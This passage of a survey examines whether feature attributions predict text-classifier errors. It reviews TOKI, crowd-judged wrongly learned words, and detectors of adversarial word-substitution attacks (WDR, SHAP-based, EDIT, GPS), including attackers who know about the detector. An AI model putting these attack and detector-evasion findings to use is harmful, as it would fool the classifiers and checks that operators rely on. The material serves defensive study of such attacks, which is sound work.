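For a new prediction, TOKI takes LIME's top words and finds the most similar pooled word for each. If that pooled word is a keyword, the new word counts as related to the class. Let $R$ be the related words and $U$ the unrelated ones. TOKI passes the prediction if

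$$\sum_{i \in R} \phi_i \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in U} \phi_i$$

and flags it otherwise. Because any single set of embeddings has its own biases, six embedding methods vote on which words are related.

Suppose a classifier assigns "The keeper saved a late penalty on Tuesday" to sport, with attributions of 0.30 for "penalty", 0.15 for "keeper", 0.25 for "Tuesday" and 0.10 for "late". The attributions for the words related to sport total 0.45 and those for the unrelated words total 0.35, so TOKI passes the prediction. If the attribution for "penalty" were only 0.15, the related total would fall to 0.30 and TOKI would flag the same prediction.

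### Human verdicts and the confidence baseline

Tung and colleagues define a trustworthy prediction as one that is correct and has a plausible reason, but their benchmark for TOKI includes only correct predictions ($t = 1$ in the notation used for error predictors). TOKI's target is whether people find the reasons sensible, and its scores can't show whether it detects errors.

The benchmark contains about 8,000 predictions from five collections. For the newest and smallest, three trained annotators labelled 245 predictions as trustworthy or untrustworthy after seeing LIME's explanation. The other human verdicts are less direct:

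- For film reviews and newsgroup posts, crowd workers saw the text with its influential words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. A confident, correct guess made the prediction trustworthy.
- For mental-health posts and hate speech, at least half of the influential words had to be among those that people had marked as reasons for the label.
- For software issue reports, raters scored whether the words were unambiguous and clearly related to the prediction. Ledel and Herbold (2022), in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, planned this rating scheme and hid the true label from the raters, so that they would judge only the explanation.

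The confidence baseline here labels a prediction untrustworthy when the classifier's confidence is below 0.9. All figures are percentages:

| Collection | Trustworthy according to people | Accuracy: TOKI | Accuracy: confidence | Untrustworthy cases caught: TOKI | Untrustworthy cases caught: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 86.9 | 93.0 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 34.0 |
| Mental-health posts | 62.0 | 87.8 | 61.5 | 77.5 | 73.2 |
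| Hate speech | 90.8 | 93.3 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 60.5 |
| Software issues | 98.0 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 68.9 | 20.0 |
| New annotations | 92.2 | 92.2 | 86.1 | 73.7 | 10.5 |

TOKI is more accurate than the confidence baseline on all five collections, by 1.4 to 29.3 percentage points. The abstract's claim of "142% higher accuracy" can't be right, because an increase that large would put even the baseline's lowest accuracy, 61.5%, above 100%.

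The second column also gives the accuracy of trusting every prediction. Confidence does worse than this on all five collections. TOKI does worse on the software issues and no better on the new annotations. By the published rates, about 89% of TOKI's flags on mental-health posts agree with people's judgments, but only about 28% do on software issues, where untrustworthy cases are rare.

Without the keyword list, TOKI's accuracy with LIME falls to between 10% and 42%, because TOKI then flags most of the predictions that people trust. Replacing LIME with deleting one word at a time lowers accuracy on hate speech from 93.3% to 85.5%, but cuts the time per prediction from about 140 seconds to 1.5.

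Confidence's poor performance has little bearing on error prediction, because confidence measures how likely a label is to be right, and all the labels here are right.

### Sensible reasons and correct labels

In an example from Tung and colleagues, a classifier confidently and correctly labels an Amazon review negative, but for a bad reason, since LIME's top words include "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When they delete some of these words, the classifier labels the review positive, although it still contains phrases such as "too slow" and "give up". Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review makes the classifier label it negative. The classifier's reliance on these words suggests that it may err on other texts, but an error predictor that flagged the original review would be wrong, because the classifier labeled that review correctly.

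The opposite case appears in *Shared Interest* by Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), which compares models' reasons with people's. One of their models predicts how a reviewer scored a beer's aroma. For one review it relied on almost all the words that people had marked as describing the aroma. Those words were favourable, and the model predicted a strongly positive score. The reviewer had given the aroma only 0.6 out of 1, so the prediction was wrong for a perfectly plausible reason. (The attributions came from integrated gradients, but the problem is the same for LIME.)

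Errors of this second kind are probably common. LIME's top words are those that push towards the predicted class, whether or not that class is right, so a classifier that has learned sensible associations will often have sensible-looking words behind its wrong answers too. When the classifier is confidently wrong, *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) gives an explanation method points if the method's words lead people to guess the same wrong class. TOKI would probably pass an explanation that scores well by this standard.

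When a class has no vocabulary of its own, even correct predictions are likely to have influential words that don't fit the class. Ledel and Herbold expected worse explanations for correct "non-bug" predictions than for correct "bug" predictions, because a classifier may recognise a non-bug mainly by the absence of words about crashes and errors. X-MAP had a similar weakness with messages that the classifier labelled legitimate.

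The evidence on how often the two targets coincide is mixed. In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) studied language models that write a short explanation with each answer. On all four tasks, plausible explanations came with correct answers much more often than implausible ones. But the raters saw the question and the answer, so they may have marked some explanations down because they could tell the answer was wrong. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which included LIME explanations, found no significant difference between people's ratings of explanations for right and wrong predictions. That study is closer to TOKI's setting than *ZARA*, whose explanations are written in sentences.

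Training can also make a classifier's explanations more plausible without making it more accurate. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, trained classifiers to rely more on words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The explanations became more plausible, but accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell slightly.

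To predict errors, TOKI would have to flag wrong predictions more often than correct ones. On software issues, it flags about 5% of correct predictions. The classifier is 94.5% accurate on that dataset, so among 1,000 predictions TOKI would flag about 47 of the 945 correct ones. If it also flagged half of the 55 wrong ones, 37% of its flags would be errors. If it flagged only 5% of the wrong ones, 5.5% of its flags would be errors, which is no better than flagging at random. Running TOKI on the wrong predictions that the benchmark left out would show how often it flags them.

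Tung and colleagues show that TOKI's word lists can help cause errors. They used the lists to choose word substitutions for an adversarial attack, which changed the classifier's label on 36% of Amazon reviews, compared with 19% for an existing attack. But they attacked a random sample of texts and did not check whether predictions that TOKI flags are easier to change than those it doesn't flag.

### Asking people which words a classifier has learned wrongly

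An earlier study, *When and Why does a Model Fail?* (Liu, Guo and Mahmud, 2021), did test judgements about words against actual errors. It examined a convolutional network, a type of model since superseded, that labels tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The network's accuracy was only 46.3% on a public test set.

They first measured each word's overall effect by removing it from the training texts and averaging the change in the classifier's probabilities. They then showed crowd workers the 2,000 words with the largest effects towards "positive" or "negative", along with dictionary definitions, and asked whether each word's direction made sense. This took about an hour and produced usable verdicts on 1,725 words, 161 of which the classifier had learned wrongly. For example, it treated the restaurant chains "panera" and "popeyes" as positive, and "netflix" and "kashmir" as negative.

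LIME then measures how much these words matter in a particular tweet. If $E$ is the set of wrongly learned words, the tweet's error score is

$$e = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} \phi_i}{\sum_{i\,:\,\phi_i > 0} \phi_i},$$

where positive attributions favour the predicted class. The classifier labels "Panera gives me diarrhea" positive, with attributions of 0.576 for "panera", 0.046 for "gives" and −0.159 for "diarrhea". The score is 0.576/0.622 = 0.93. For "Panera is good", also labelled positive, "panera" has 0.153 and "good" 0.152, so the score is 0.50. The method ranks the two correctly, but even the strictest threshold in the main results, 0.4, would flag both.

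In the public test set, 932 tweets contained at least one of the wrongly learned words. With a threshold of 0, the method flagged 49% of these tweets, and 67.7% of the flagged predictions were wrong. With a threshold of 0.4, the method flagged fewer tweets, and 85.9% of the flagged predictions were wrong. Liu and colleagues also collected 3,111 tweets by searching for the 161 words. The method flagged 58% of these at a threshold of 0, and 70.5% of the flagged predictions were wrong. At 0.4, this share rose to 90.8%.

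These figures look less impressive given that the classifier mislabeled 54% of the public test set, so flagging tweets at random would be right about 54% of the time. The method also can't flag a tweet that contains none of the 161 words, and only 60 of those words occur in the public test set. Liu and colleagues do not report what share of all errors they found.

Of the 100 tweets that the method ranked most suspect, 82% were errors, against 71% for the confidence baseline. For the top 400, the figures were almost equal, at 69.8% and 69.2%. The baseline had little room to do better, because with three classes the highest probability is never below one third. If the probabilities were accurate, even the least certain predictions would be right at least a third of the time, which would cap the baseline's precision at about 67%. The more useful result is that about 40% of the errors the method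 caught at the 0.4 threshold had a confidence above 0.7, so the baseline would have ranked them as fairly safe.

It is harder to tell how much of this is due to LIME. The crowd workers supplied the knowledge that a restaurant's name is not praise, which is in neither the attributions nor the classifier. Liu and colleagues did not test the simpler rule of flagging any tweet that contains a wrongly learned word and has the label that word suggests. Precision rose with the threshold, which suggests that the size of the attribution does help, but the rise may partly reflect short tweets, where one word naturally dominates.

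Features other than attributions can also predict errors better than confidence does. In *Accountable Error Characterization*, Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021) trained a random forest to predict a sentiment classifier's errors from features such as counts of emotion words and named entities. Of the 40 tweets the forest ranked most suspect, 83% were errors, compared with 75% when tweets were ranked by confidence, though confidence did better on the first ten. The classifiers and test sets differ too much to compare this method directly with the attribution-based one.

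### Trigger words in harmful-content detection

Errors are hardest for a check like TOKI's to catch when the influential word fits the predicted class. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) describes such errors in a RoBERTa classifier that labels comments on news websites toxic or non-toxic. The classifier is 94% accurate on 4,000 test comments, but 118 of the 314 comments it labels toxic are non-toxic according to the dataset.

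In some of these false positives, SHAP gave most of the weight to a single trigger word, such as a swear word or a political term. One wrongly flagged comment sarcastically describes "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses". A swear word is closely related to toxicity, so a test of relatedness would probably miss the error. But the error might be detectable because one word carries nearly all the weight.

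However, Dhara and Sheth only discuss selected examples and do not train or test an error predictor. It is also unclear whether concentrated attributions distinguish errors from correct flags, because they report that a few insulting words dominate in correctly flagged comments too. A first test would be to measure the top word's share of the total attribution in each of the 314 flagged comments and check whether that share separates the 118 mistakes from the 196 correct flags better than the classifier's confidence does.

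## Detecting adversarially altered text from word-level effects

A classifier can give too much weight to a single word, and an attacker can exploit this weakness. The attacks in this section replace a few words with similar ones, so that the text reads much the same but the classifier changes its label. They differ from attacks that add misleading sentences to question-answering passages. Several groups have trained detectors to recognise altered texts by how much each word affects the classifier's output. These detectors find most of the attacks in their tests, but almost none of the studies checked whether they also find the classifier's other mistakes.

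Adversarial changes should be detectable from word-level effects because attacks typically replace as few words as possible. Most of the text still supports the original label, and the new label depends on the replacements, so removing one of them should move the output sharply back toward the original label. In an ordinary text, several words usually support the label, and removing any one of them changes the output little.

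### The spread of attributions in images

The idea came from image classification. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, blank out one feature of an image at a time and record how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

$$\phi_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)}),$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image without feature $i$. This leave-one-out attribution needs one query per feature, whereas LIME and SHAP try many random combinations. Yang and colleagues found that the attributions of attacked images were more spread out than those of normal ones. They measured the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and flagged images with a large one.

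The method did poorly when the attack had made the classifier confident in the wrong class. This suggests that the spread at the output partly measures low confidence, which a much simpler baseline also measures. The remedy was to compute the same spread for neurons in the network's middle layers, which still showed signs of uncertainty, and to combine the results with logistic regression.

### Removing one word at a time

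Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, apply a similar idea to text. They replace each word in turn with a token that stands for an unknown word, and compute a score they call Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR):

$$\text{WDR}_i = F_c(x_{\setminus i}) - \max_{y \ne c} F_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Here $F$ gives the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, and $c$ is the class the network predicts for the complete text. The score is the logit for $c$ minus the highest logit among the other classes, both computed with the word removed. A negative score means that removing the word changed the prediction.

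In their example, a classifier correctly labels a film review negative when it calls the film the "worst trash" and a "sick joke". An attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier then labels the review positive.

| Word removed | Original review | Altered review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
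| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Without "tough", the altered review has logits of −1.50 for positive and 2.14 for negative, so the score is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. The original review keeps its label without "worst".

The attack also changes the effects of words it leaves in place. Removing "absolutely" reduces the classifier's lead by 0.03 points in the original review and by 3.23 in the altered one. The prediction for the altered review is sensitive to word removal throughout the text, and the classifier was less sure of it to begin with. WDR also records the lead that remains after a word is removed, whereas an attribution records the amount lost. A word with no effect gets the full lead as its WDR score, so the scores also reflect the classifier's confidence.

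Because texts differ in length, Mosca and colleagues sort the scores, pad the list with zeros and pass it to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The five other learning methods they tried did almost as well. The first three scores in the list influenced the detector most, which fits their observation that replacing two or three words is usually enough for an attack. They say the list starts with the largest scores, but their interpretation works only if it starts with the lowest. The largest scores belong to words that hardly matter, and would mostly repeat the classifier's confidence.

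### Results against a frequency-based detector

Their main comparison is with Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions (FGWS), a detector from 2021. Attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, so FGWS swaps rare words for more frequent synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its prediction then falls sharply.

Mosca and colleagues trained their detector on 1,500 IMDb film reviews and 1,500 versions altered by an attack called PWWS. The base classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model since superseded. They then tested the detector, without retraining it, after changing the classifier, the dataset or the attack. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that are flagged).

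| Test setting | WDR | FGWS |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.1 | 89.5 |
| Classifier: BERT | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| Classifier: LSTM | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Classifier: convolutional network | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| Data: AG News (news topics) | 93.1 | 89.5 |
| Data: short Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 74.1 | 78.9 |
| Attack: TextFooler | 94.2 | 86.0 |
| Attack: IGA | 88.5 | 83.8 |
| Attack: BAE | 88.0 | 65.6 |

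A second detector, trained on 2,400 news texts, gave similar results. Over all 28 settings, WDR's average lead is 9.0 points. Most of this lead comes from the six settings with BAE, an attack that uses a language model to choose replacements that suit the context. Without them, the average lead is 3.2 points. On IMDb, FGWS caught only about half of the BAE attacks, while WDR caught 96%. This is the study's best evidence that the classifier's reaction to a word carries information that the word's frequency does not.

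But the largest leads are probably overstated, because the two columns seem to use different kinds of F1. The recall and precision that Mosca and colleagues report for WDR fit an F1 averaged over attacked and clean texts. FGWS's lowest score, 29.4 with a recall of 18.5%, makes sense only as the F1 for attacks alone, because as an average it would mean that FGWS flagged more than half of the clean texts. Averaged the same way as WDR's, FGWS's score in that setting would be about 48.5, still well below WDR's 68.5.

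WDR did worst on the short reviews. Mosca and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a short text may contain only a few words that matter, so removing one has a large effect even in a text that nobody has tampered with. A review consisting only of "Simply dreadful" depends on one word but is still easy to classify correctly.

Half of the texts in these tests are attacks, far more than most systems would encounter. At its default threshold, the detector catches 95.2% of attacks and wrongly flags 10.5% of clean texts. If one text in a hundred were an attack, only about 8% of the texts it flags would be attacks. A lower threshold catches 98.4% of attacks but wrongly flags 17.7% of clean texts.

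### A detector trained on SHAP values

Members of the same research group also trained a detector directly on SHAP values. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, used a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network, as the base classifier and attacked it only with PWWS. They cut or padded every text to 100 tokens and computed a SHAP value for each token and class. The detector receives these values in the order of the text, so a news story with four possible topics becomes a list of 400 numbers. The list shows the position of each influential word but not the word itself.

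They tried a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine as detectors. The table gives the best F1 of the three.

| Dataset | Texts, half of them altered | SHAP detector | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100,000 | 91 | not given |
| IMDb | 3,580 | 96 | 77 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 3,162 | 77 | 63 |
| Yelp | 940 | 94 | not given |

The FGWS figures come from the FGWS paper, so the two methods were not tested on the same texts. The Yelp result comes from a test set of only 188 texts. The forest's performance levelled off at about 3,000 training examples and the neural network's at about 4,000, which is similar to the number Mosca and colleagues used.

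A linear detector reached an F1 of only 67 on AG News, while the others reached 90 or 91. This makes sense because an altered word can appear anywhere in the text, so a high SHAP value at position 40 means little by itself. Adding the classifier's predicted class to the detector's input made no difference. Because of local accuracy, the SHAP values already contain the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it.

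The detectors transferred poorly to other datasets. One trained on Yelp scored 71 on IMDb and 66 on SST-2. One trained on IMDb scored 56 on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 scored 42 on IMDb. Random guessing would score about 50. Huber and colleagues did not test transfer to other attacks or classifiers.

### Both detectors on the same data

Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023) later compared the two methods directly in *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*, which proposed a system that detects altered texts and tries to repair them. They revised it in October 2025 under the name Alert-ME. The system's detector, EDIT, summarises a text by statistics such as the mean, variance and skewness of its attention weights, gradients and word frequencies, and passes them to a set of decision trees.

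For each classifier and dataset, Sabir and colleagues used about 1,000 clean texts and 1,000 altered by BAE, PWWS or DeepWordBug, which introduces misspellings. All three detectors were trained on the same data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Classifier | WDR | SHAP | EDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 87.8 | 78.1 | 88.3 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 83.5 | 74.1 | 85.8 |
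| IMDb | BERT | 87.8 | 73.1 | 90.8 |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.2 | 87.5 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 82.3 | 78.3 | 89.1 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 81.5 | 70.3 | 88.5 |
| Yelp | BERT | 92.0 | 67.3 | 93.3 |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 90.8 | 70.2 | 94.5 |

WDR beats the SHAP detector every time, by 15 points on average. It is also faster, taking 4 to 8 seconds per text rather than 10 to 26. EDIT takes at most 0.15 seconds but needs access to the network's internals.

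Two differences might explain why the simpler scores work better. The simpler scores are sorted, so the most suspicious word always occupies the same place in the list, while the SHAP detector has to learn to recognise it at each of 100 positions. SHAP also averages a word's effect over texts with many other words missing, and the replaced word may have little influence in those texts. Sorting the SHAP values before training would show how much the first difference matters, but Sabir and colleagues did not try this.

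EDIT performed well on attacks absent from its training data, with a median accuracy of 95.5% on TextFooler and 94.0% on TextBugger. Its median accuracy was lower, at 83.5%, on BAE, which was in the training data. WDR scored 85.0% on BAE, so EDIT was not the most accurate detector for every attack, although the paper says it was.

### Gradients and internal representations

Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a word's embedding, and computing them is much faster than removing the words one by one. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes four gradient-based attributions for each word. Each set of attributions goes to its own small neural network, and a final layer combines the four outputs. The training data never included the attack used for testing. On BERT, F1 ranged from 89.9 to 97.5 over three datasets and four attacks, about three points above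 WDR on average. However, the WDR figures came from earlier work that trained WDR on a single attack, while TextShield trained on three.

The newest detector, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026), picks the 20 words with the largest gradients, masks them one at a time, and measures how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moves. A neural network then takes these movements and the gradient scores as input. The classifiers were RoBERTa (2019) and DeBERTa-V3 (2021), so even this recent work does not cover large language models used as classifiers.

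GPS averaged 88.5% accuracy over 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack. A version of TextShield that Tuck and Verma rebuilt from its description averaged 84.2%. Detection usually transferred well to new data, but the F1 of a detector trained on misspellings fell from 94 to 65 on BERT-Attack, which replaces whole words.

In one of their control experiments, masking the most important words moved the representation of an altered text 1.93 times as far as that of a clean text. Masking random words gave a ratio of 1.88. As with "absolutely" in the film review, altered texts seem to be fragile throughout, not just at the replaced words. The usual explanation for why these methods work, that the prediction depends on a few words, is therefore incomplete at best.

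Detection did get worse with random words, falling to 77.5% on average. But random selection also removed the gradient scores from the detector's input, and those scores carry the classifier's confidence. They are gradients of the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. With two classes and a lead $m$ of the predicted class's logit over the other,

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial e_i} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_i},$$

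where $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$. All the scores shrink towards zero as the classifier becomes more certain. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from knowing the classifier's confidence and not from choosing the right words to mask.

ML-LOO's original measure has also been applied to text. Tuck and Verma describe TextDefense, a 2025 detector that flags a text by how widely its word-importance scores are dispersed. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) instead aims to guarantee that an explanation will name some of the words an attacker changed. The guarantee applies to classifiers that take a vote over many random samples of a text's words (10,000 by default). It gets weaker as the attacker changes more words, and it doesn't cover whether the prediction is right.

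### Attackers who know about the detector

These results would mean less if attackers could easily avoid detection. Mosca and colleagues left that question to future work. Sabir and colleagues tested attackers who knew how EDIT works and tried to keep its features close to those of the original text. In many tests, these attackers succeeded less than 14% of the time, whereas one ordinary attack, not designed to evade the detector, succeeded 36% of the time.

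The informed attacks did worse than the ordinary attack, which suggests that the test restricted them too much. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use the ordinary attack, so a well-designed informed attack should do at least as well. Stronger informed attacks may exist, and the detector may be easier to evade than these results suggest.

### What word counts would see

Sorting the scores discards which word each one belongs to, so the WDR detector receives the number −3.64 but not the word "tough". Someone who reads "the tough trash" will notice the odd phrase, and a predictor using bag-of-words features could learn which unusual words an attack tends to insert, without extra queries.

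Because the detector discards the words themselves, it can work on subjects it wasn't trained on. WDR scored 93.1 on news after training on film reviews, and 91.4 on film reviews after training on news. A predictor that had learned the odd words in film reviews would probably be of little use on news.

Sabir and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They tried to identify the changed words in texts already known to be altered. One method used only each word's frequency, with no information about the classifier. A second used explanation scores, and a third measured how far the classifier's confidence fell when each word was masked. The figures are balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

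| Dataset and classifier | Word frequency | Explanation score | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 70.9 | 64.0 | 61.4 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 69.5 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| IMDb, BERT | 61.5 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| IMDb, RoBERTa | 62.3 | 64.8 | 62.5 |
| SST-2, BERT | 64.2 | 68.9 | 66.4 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 63.3 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| Yelp, BERT | 67.9 | 66.9 | 64.6 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 69.3 | 70.3 | 60.2 |

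Word frequency averaged 66.1%, slightly ahead of explanation scores at 65.0% and masking at 62.1%. A method that combined all three with grammatical and other clues reached 71.2%, so the signals seem to complement one another. On AG News with RoBERTa, though, the combination was only 0.3 points better than frequency alone.

None of the studies compares its detector with one trained on the word counts of the same texts. FGWS is only a partial substitute because it applies a fixed rule to word frequencies and cannot learn which words a particular attack tends to use.

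### Detecting an attack and predicting an error

In these tests, as in the attack benchmarks described earlier, the attacked texts are nearly the same set as the texts the classifier gets wrong. Tuck and Verma discard every attack that fails to change the label, and Shen and colleagues select only successful attacks. Mosca and colleagues and Huber and colleagues define an adversarial text as one whose predicted label has changed. The classifier gets most of the clean texts right, because attack software generally skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong.

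Failed attacks matter because an alteration can disturb a classifier, or change its explanation, without changing its prediction. Sabir and colleagues ran one experiment that included many of them. They altered AG News texts to fool one classifier and then sent them to another, which often still gave the right label. They report how many texts fooled the second classifier, how many EDIT flagged, and how many both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The BAE figures are consistent only if the flagged share refers to all the altered texts. On that reading, the numbers per 100 texts are:

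| BAE texts made for → sent to | Fooled the classifier | Flagged | Fooled it and escaped | Flagged but classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT → RoBERTa | 42 | 49 | 6 | 13 |
| RoBERTa → BERT | 28 | 67 | 3 | 42 |

The last column follows from the others. In the second row, EDIT caught 25 of the 28 errors but also flagged 42 correct predictions, so only 37% of its flags were errors, compared with 73% in the first row. With PWWS and TextFooler, at most 14% of the texts fooled the second classifier while EDIT flagged at least 64%, so no more than 22% of the flags can have been errors. EDIT's flags were correct as detections of altered text, since all these texts had been altered, but using them to predict errors would have meant rejecting many correct predictions.

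Ordinary mistakes may look quite different from attacks. If a classifier misses the sarcasm in the review "A brilliant, moving masterpiece, said nobody", three words support its wrong label, and removing any one of them leaves two. The review therefore resembles unaltered text in the effects that a detector such as WDR uses. Mistakes made with low confidence are more likely to resemble attacks, but the confidence baseline would also find many of those.

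How much this matters depends on what share of ordinary mistakes an attack detector flags, which nobody has measured. Suppose a system receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are successful attacks, and the classifier is wrong on 8% of the rest, or 792 texts. Suppose also that the detector flags 95.2% of attacks and 10.5% of correctly classified texts, as WDR does. If it also flags 10.5% of ordinary mistakes, it finds about 178 of the 892 errors, or 20%. If it flags half of the ordinary mistakes, it finds 55% of the errors.

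Existing data are enough to measure this share, since every test collection contains unaltered texts that the classifier gets wrong. The same experiment should include the confidence baseline, which is missing from the detectors' main comparisons even though the detectors' features include the classifier's confidence in some form. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which tends to leave the classifier with low confidence, so confidence alone may detect many of them.

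## Using attributions to judge models and data under distribution shift

Ye and Durrett predicted errors one input at a time, and attributions improved those predictions only slightly on naturally shifted questions. Developers also have to judge whole models and datasets, for example when they choose a classifier for a new kind of text or check whether a deployed one still works. Averaging attributions over many inputs might help with these decisions even if the attributions for each input are noisy.

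### Ranking models from ten examples

In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal, Ye and Durrett (2023) consider a developer who has several classifiers with similar accuracy on familiar data. The developer labels ten examples from a new source and wants to know which classifier will do best there. The obvious method is to count each classifier's right answers on these ten. Singhal and colleagues compared this with scores they call factors, most of which are meant to measure how much a model relies on a suspected shortcut.

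A factor $f$ turns the attributions for one example into a single number, and a model's score is the average over the ten examples:

$$F(M) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} f\big(x_j,\ \phi_M(x_j)\big).$$

A higher score should mean that the model relies more on the shortcut, so it gets a lower rank. Singhal and colleagues drew ten examples at random 400 to 500 times and counted how often each method ranked a pair of models in the same order as their accuracy on the full test set. Guessing would be right half the time.

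Their main tests use data designed to expose shortcuts:

- PAWS contains pairs of sentences with swapped words, such as "Is the train from Leeds to York late?" and "Is the train from York to Leeds late?" A model that relies on shared words will call them paraphrases. The tailored factor is the average attribution of the swapped words.
- In the first part of HANS, the test set from *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, the hypothesis repeats a run of words from the premise. The factor compares the attributions of the shared words in the two sentences.
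- In the second part of HANS, the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, as when "Unless the pilot slept, the crew left" is paired with "The pilot slept". The factor is the attribution of control words such as "unless".

They also tried general factors, such as the total attribution of the first sentence minus that of the second. To get models that differed in quality but not in architecture, they fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa on small amounts of data from the new source. The four copies for PAWS ranged in accuracy from 35% to 91%. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method got right.

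| Ranking method | PAWS | HANS, repeated words | HANS, clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten examples | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Tailored factor, SHAP | 91.4 | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Tailored factor, LIME | 98.2 | 88.5 | 79.4 |
| Tailored factor, integrated gradients | 85.6 | 85.8 | 79.2 |
| General factors, SHAP | 57–74 | 50–69 | 51–75 |

With SHAP, the tailored factors outperform a simple count of right answers on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 5.5 points. But Singhal and colleagues chose SHAP for their main results because it had done best in this setting. With LIME, the tailored factors outperform the count only on PAWS, though by a wide margin, and with integrated gradients they never do. The general factors, which need no knowledge of the shortcut, do much worse than the count.

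Counting is a strong baseline partly because these datasets were designed so that a model that follows the shortcut gets the examples wrong. Accuracy on them therefore already measures reliance on the shortcut. Confidence is nearly useless on HANS and misleading on PAWS, where the worse models are usually more confident.

Factors have a clearer advantage when two models are nearly equally accurate. In a simpler artificial task, every positive training sentence contains both the word "the" and a grammatical feature, such as an irregular past verb, and the test sentences separate the two. One pair of models had accuracies of 95% and 98%. The LIME factor ranked this pair correctly every time, while accuracy on ten examples did so 58% of the time. If the models' errors are independent, they tie on more than half of all sets of ten, and breaking ties at random gives the right order about 61% of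 the time, close to the observed rate. To rank the pair correctly by accuracy nine times in ten, a developer would have to label roughly 120 examples.

For this task, though, the factor's designer has to know which grammatical feature matters, and Singhal and colleagues admit that this knowledge is almost enough to reconstruct the dataset. They also cite research on images in which attributions failed to reveal shortcuts that nobody had suspected.

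### Factors that recognise the architecture

The factors become unreliable when the models have different architectures. The next table compares two RoBERTa models with ELECTRA and DeBERTa on PAWS, using SHAP. (All of these models have since been superseded.) The weaker model of each pair comes first, with its true accuracy in brackets.

| Pair | Accuracy on ten examples | Swapped words | Shared words | Difference of sums |
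|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa A (69.7), ELECTRA (80.5) | 77.4 | 93.4 | 0 | 99.8 |
| RoBERTa A (69.7), DeBERTa (71.8) | 54.6 | 93.4 | 0 | 100 |
| ELECTRA (80.5), RoBERTa B (82.9) | 55.2 | 65.0 | 99.6 | 0 |
| DeBERTa (71.8), RoBERTa B (82.9) | 67.2 | 47.6 | 99.6 | 0 |
| DeBERTa (71.8), ELECTRA (80.5) | 64.4 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 88.0 |

The last two factors are almost always completely right or completely wrong because they distinguish RoBERTa from the other two architectures but don't measure how well it works. The difference of sums places both RoBERTa models below the other architectures, which is correct for the weak RoBERTa and wrong for the strong one. The shared-words factor places both above. None of the factors uses the true labels, so a developer could compute them on thousands of unlabelled texts, but more texts wouldn't help here because the rankings are already consistent, even when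 their order is wrong.

Attributions look better in a pooled result from the same study, where the difference of sums was right 83.1% of the time over three pairs of models on each dataset, compared with 61.0% for accuracy on ten examples. But Singhal and colleagues point out that with so few pairs, a factor that always prefers one architecture can score well by luck. Over the five pairs in the table, the difference of sums averages 58% and the simple count 64%.

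Singhal and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a small labelled sample is the quick and reliable choice. Factors seem most useful for comparing successive versions of one model, once someone has checked that the factor ranks earlier versions correctly.

### Detecting a change in explanations

Developers usually have no labels for the new texts a deployed classifier receives. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) report in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that monitoring services from Amazon and Google track feature attributions and treat a change in them as a possible sign of worse performance. They add that nobody has established when this sign is reliable.

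Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, gave such changes a name and a definition: a statistical difference between the attributions for old data and those for new data. A longer paper with the same main title, by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), turns the definition into a detector:

1. Train the base model $f$ on old data.
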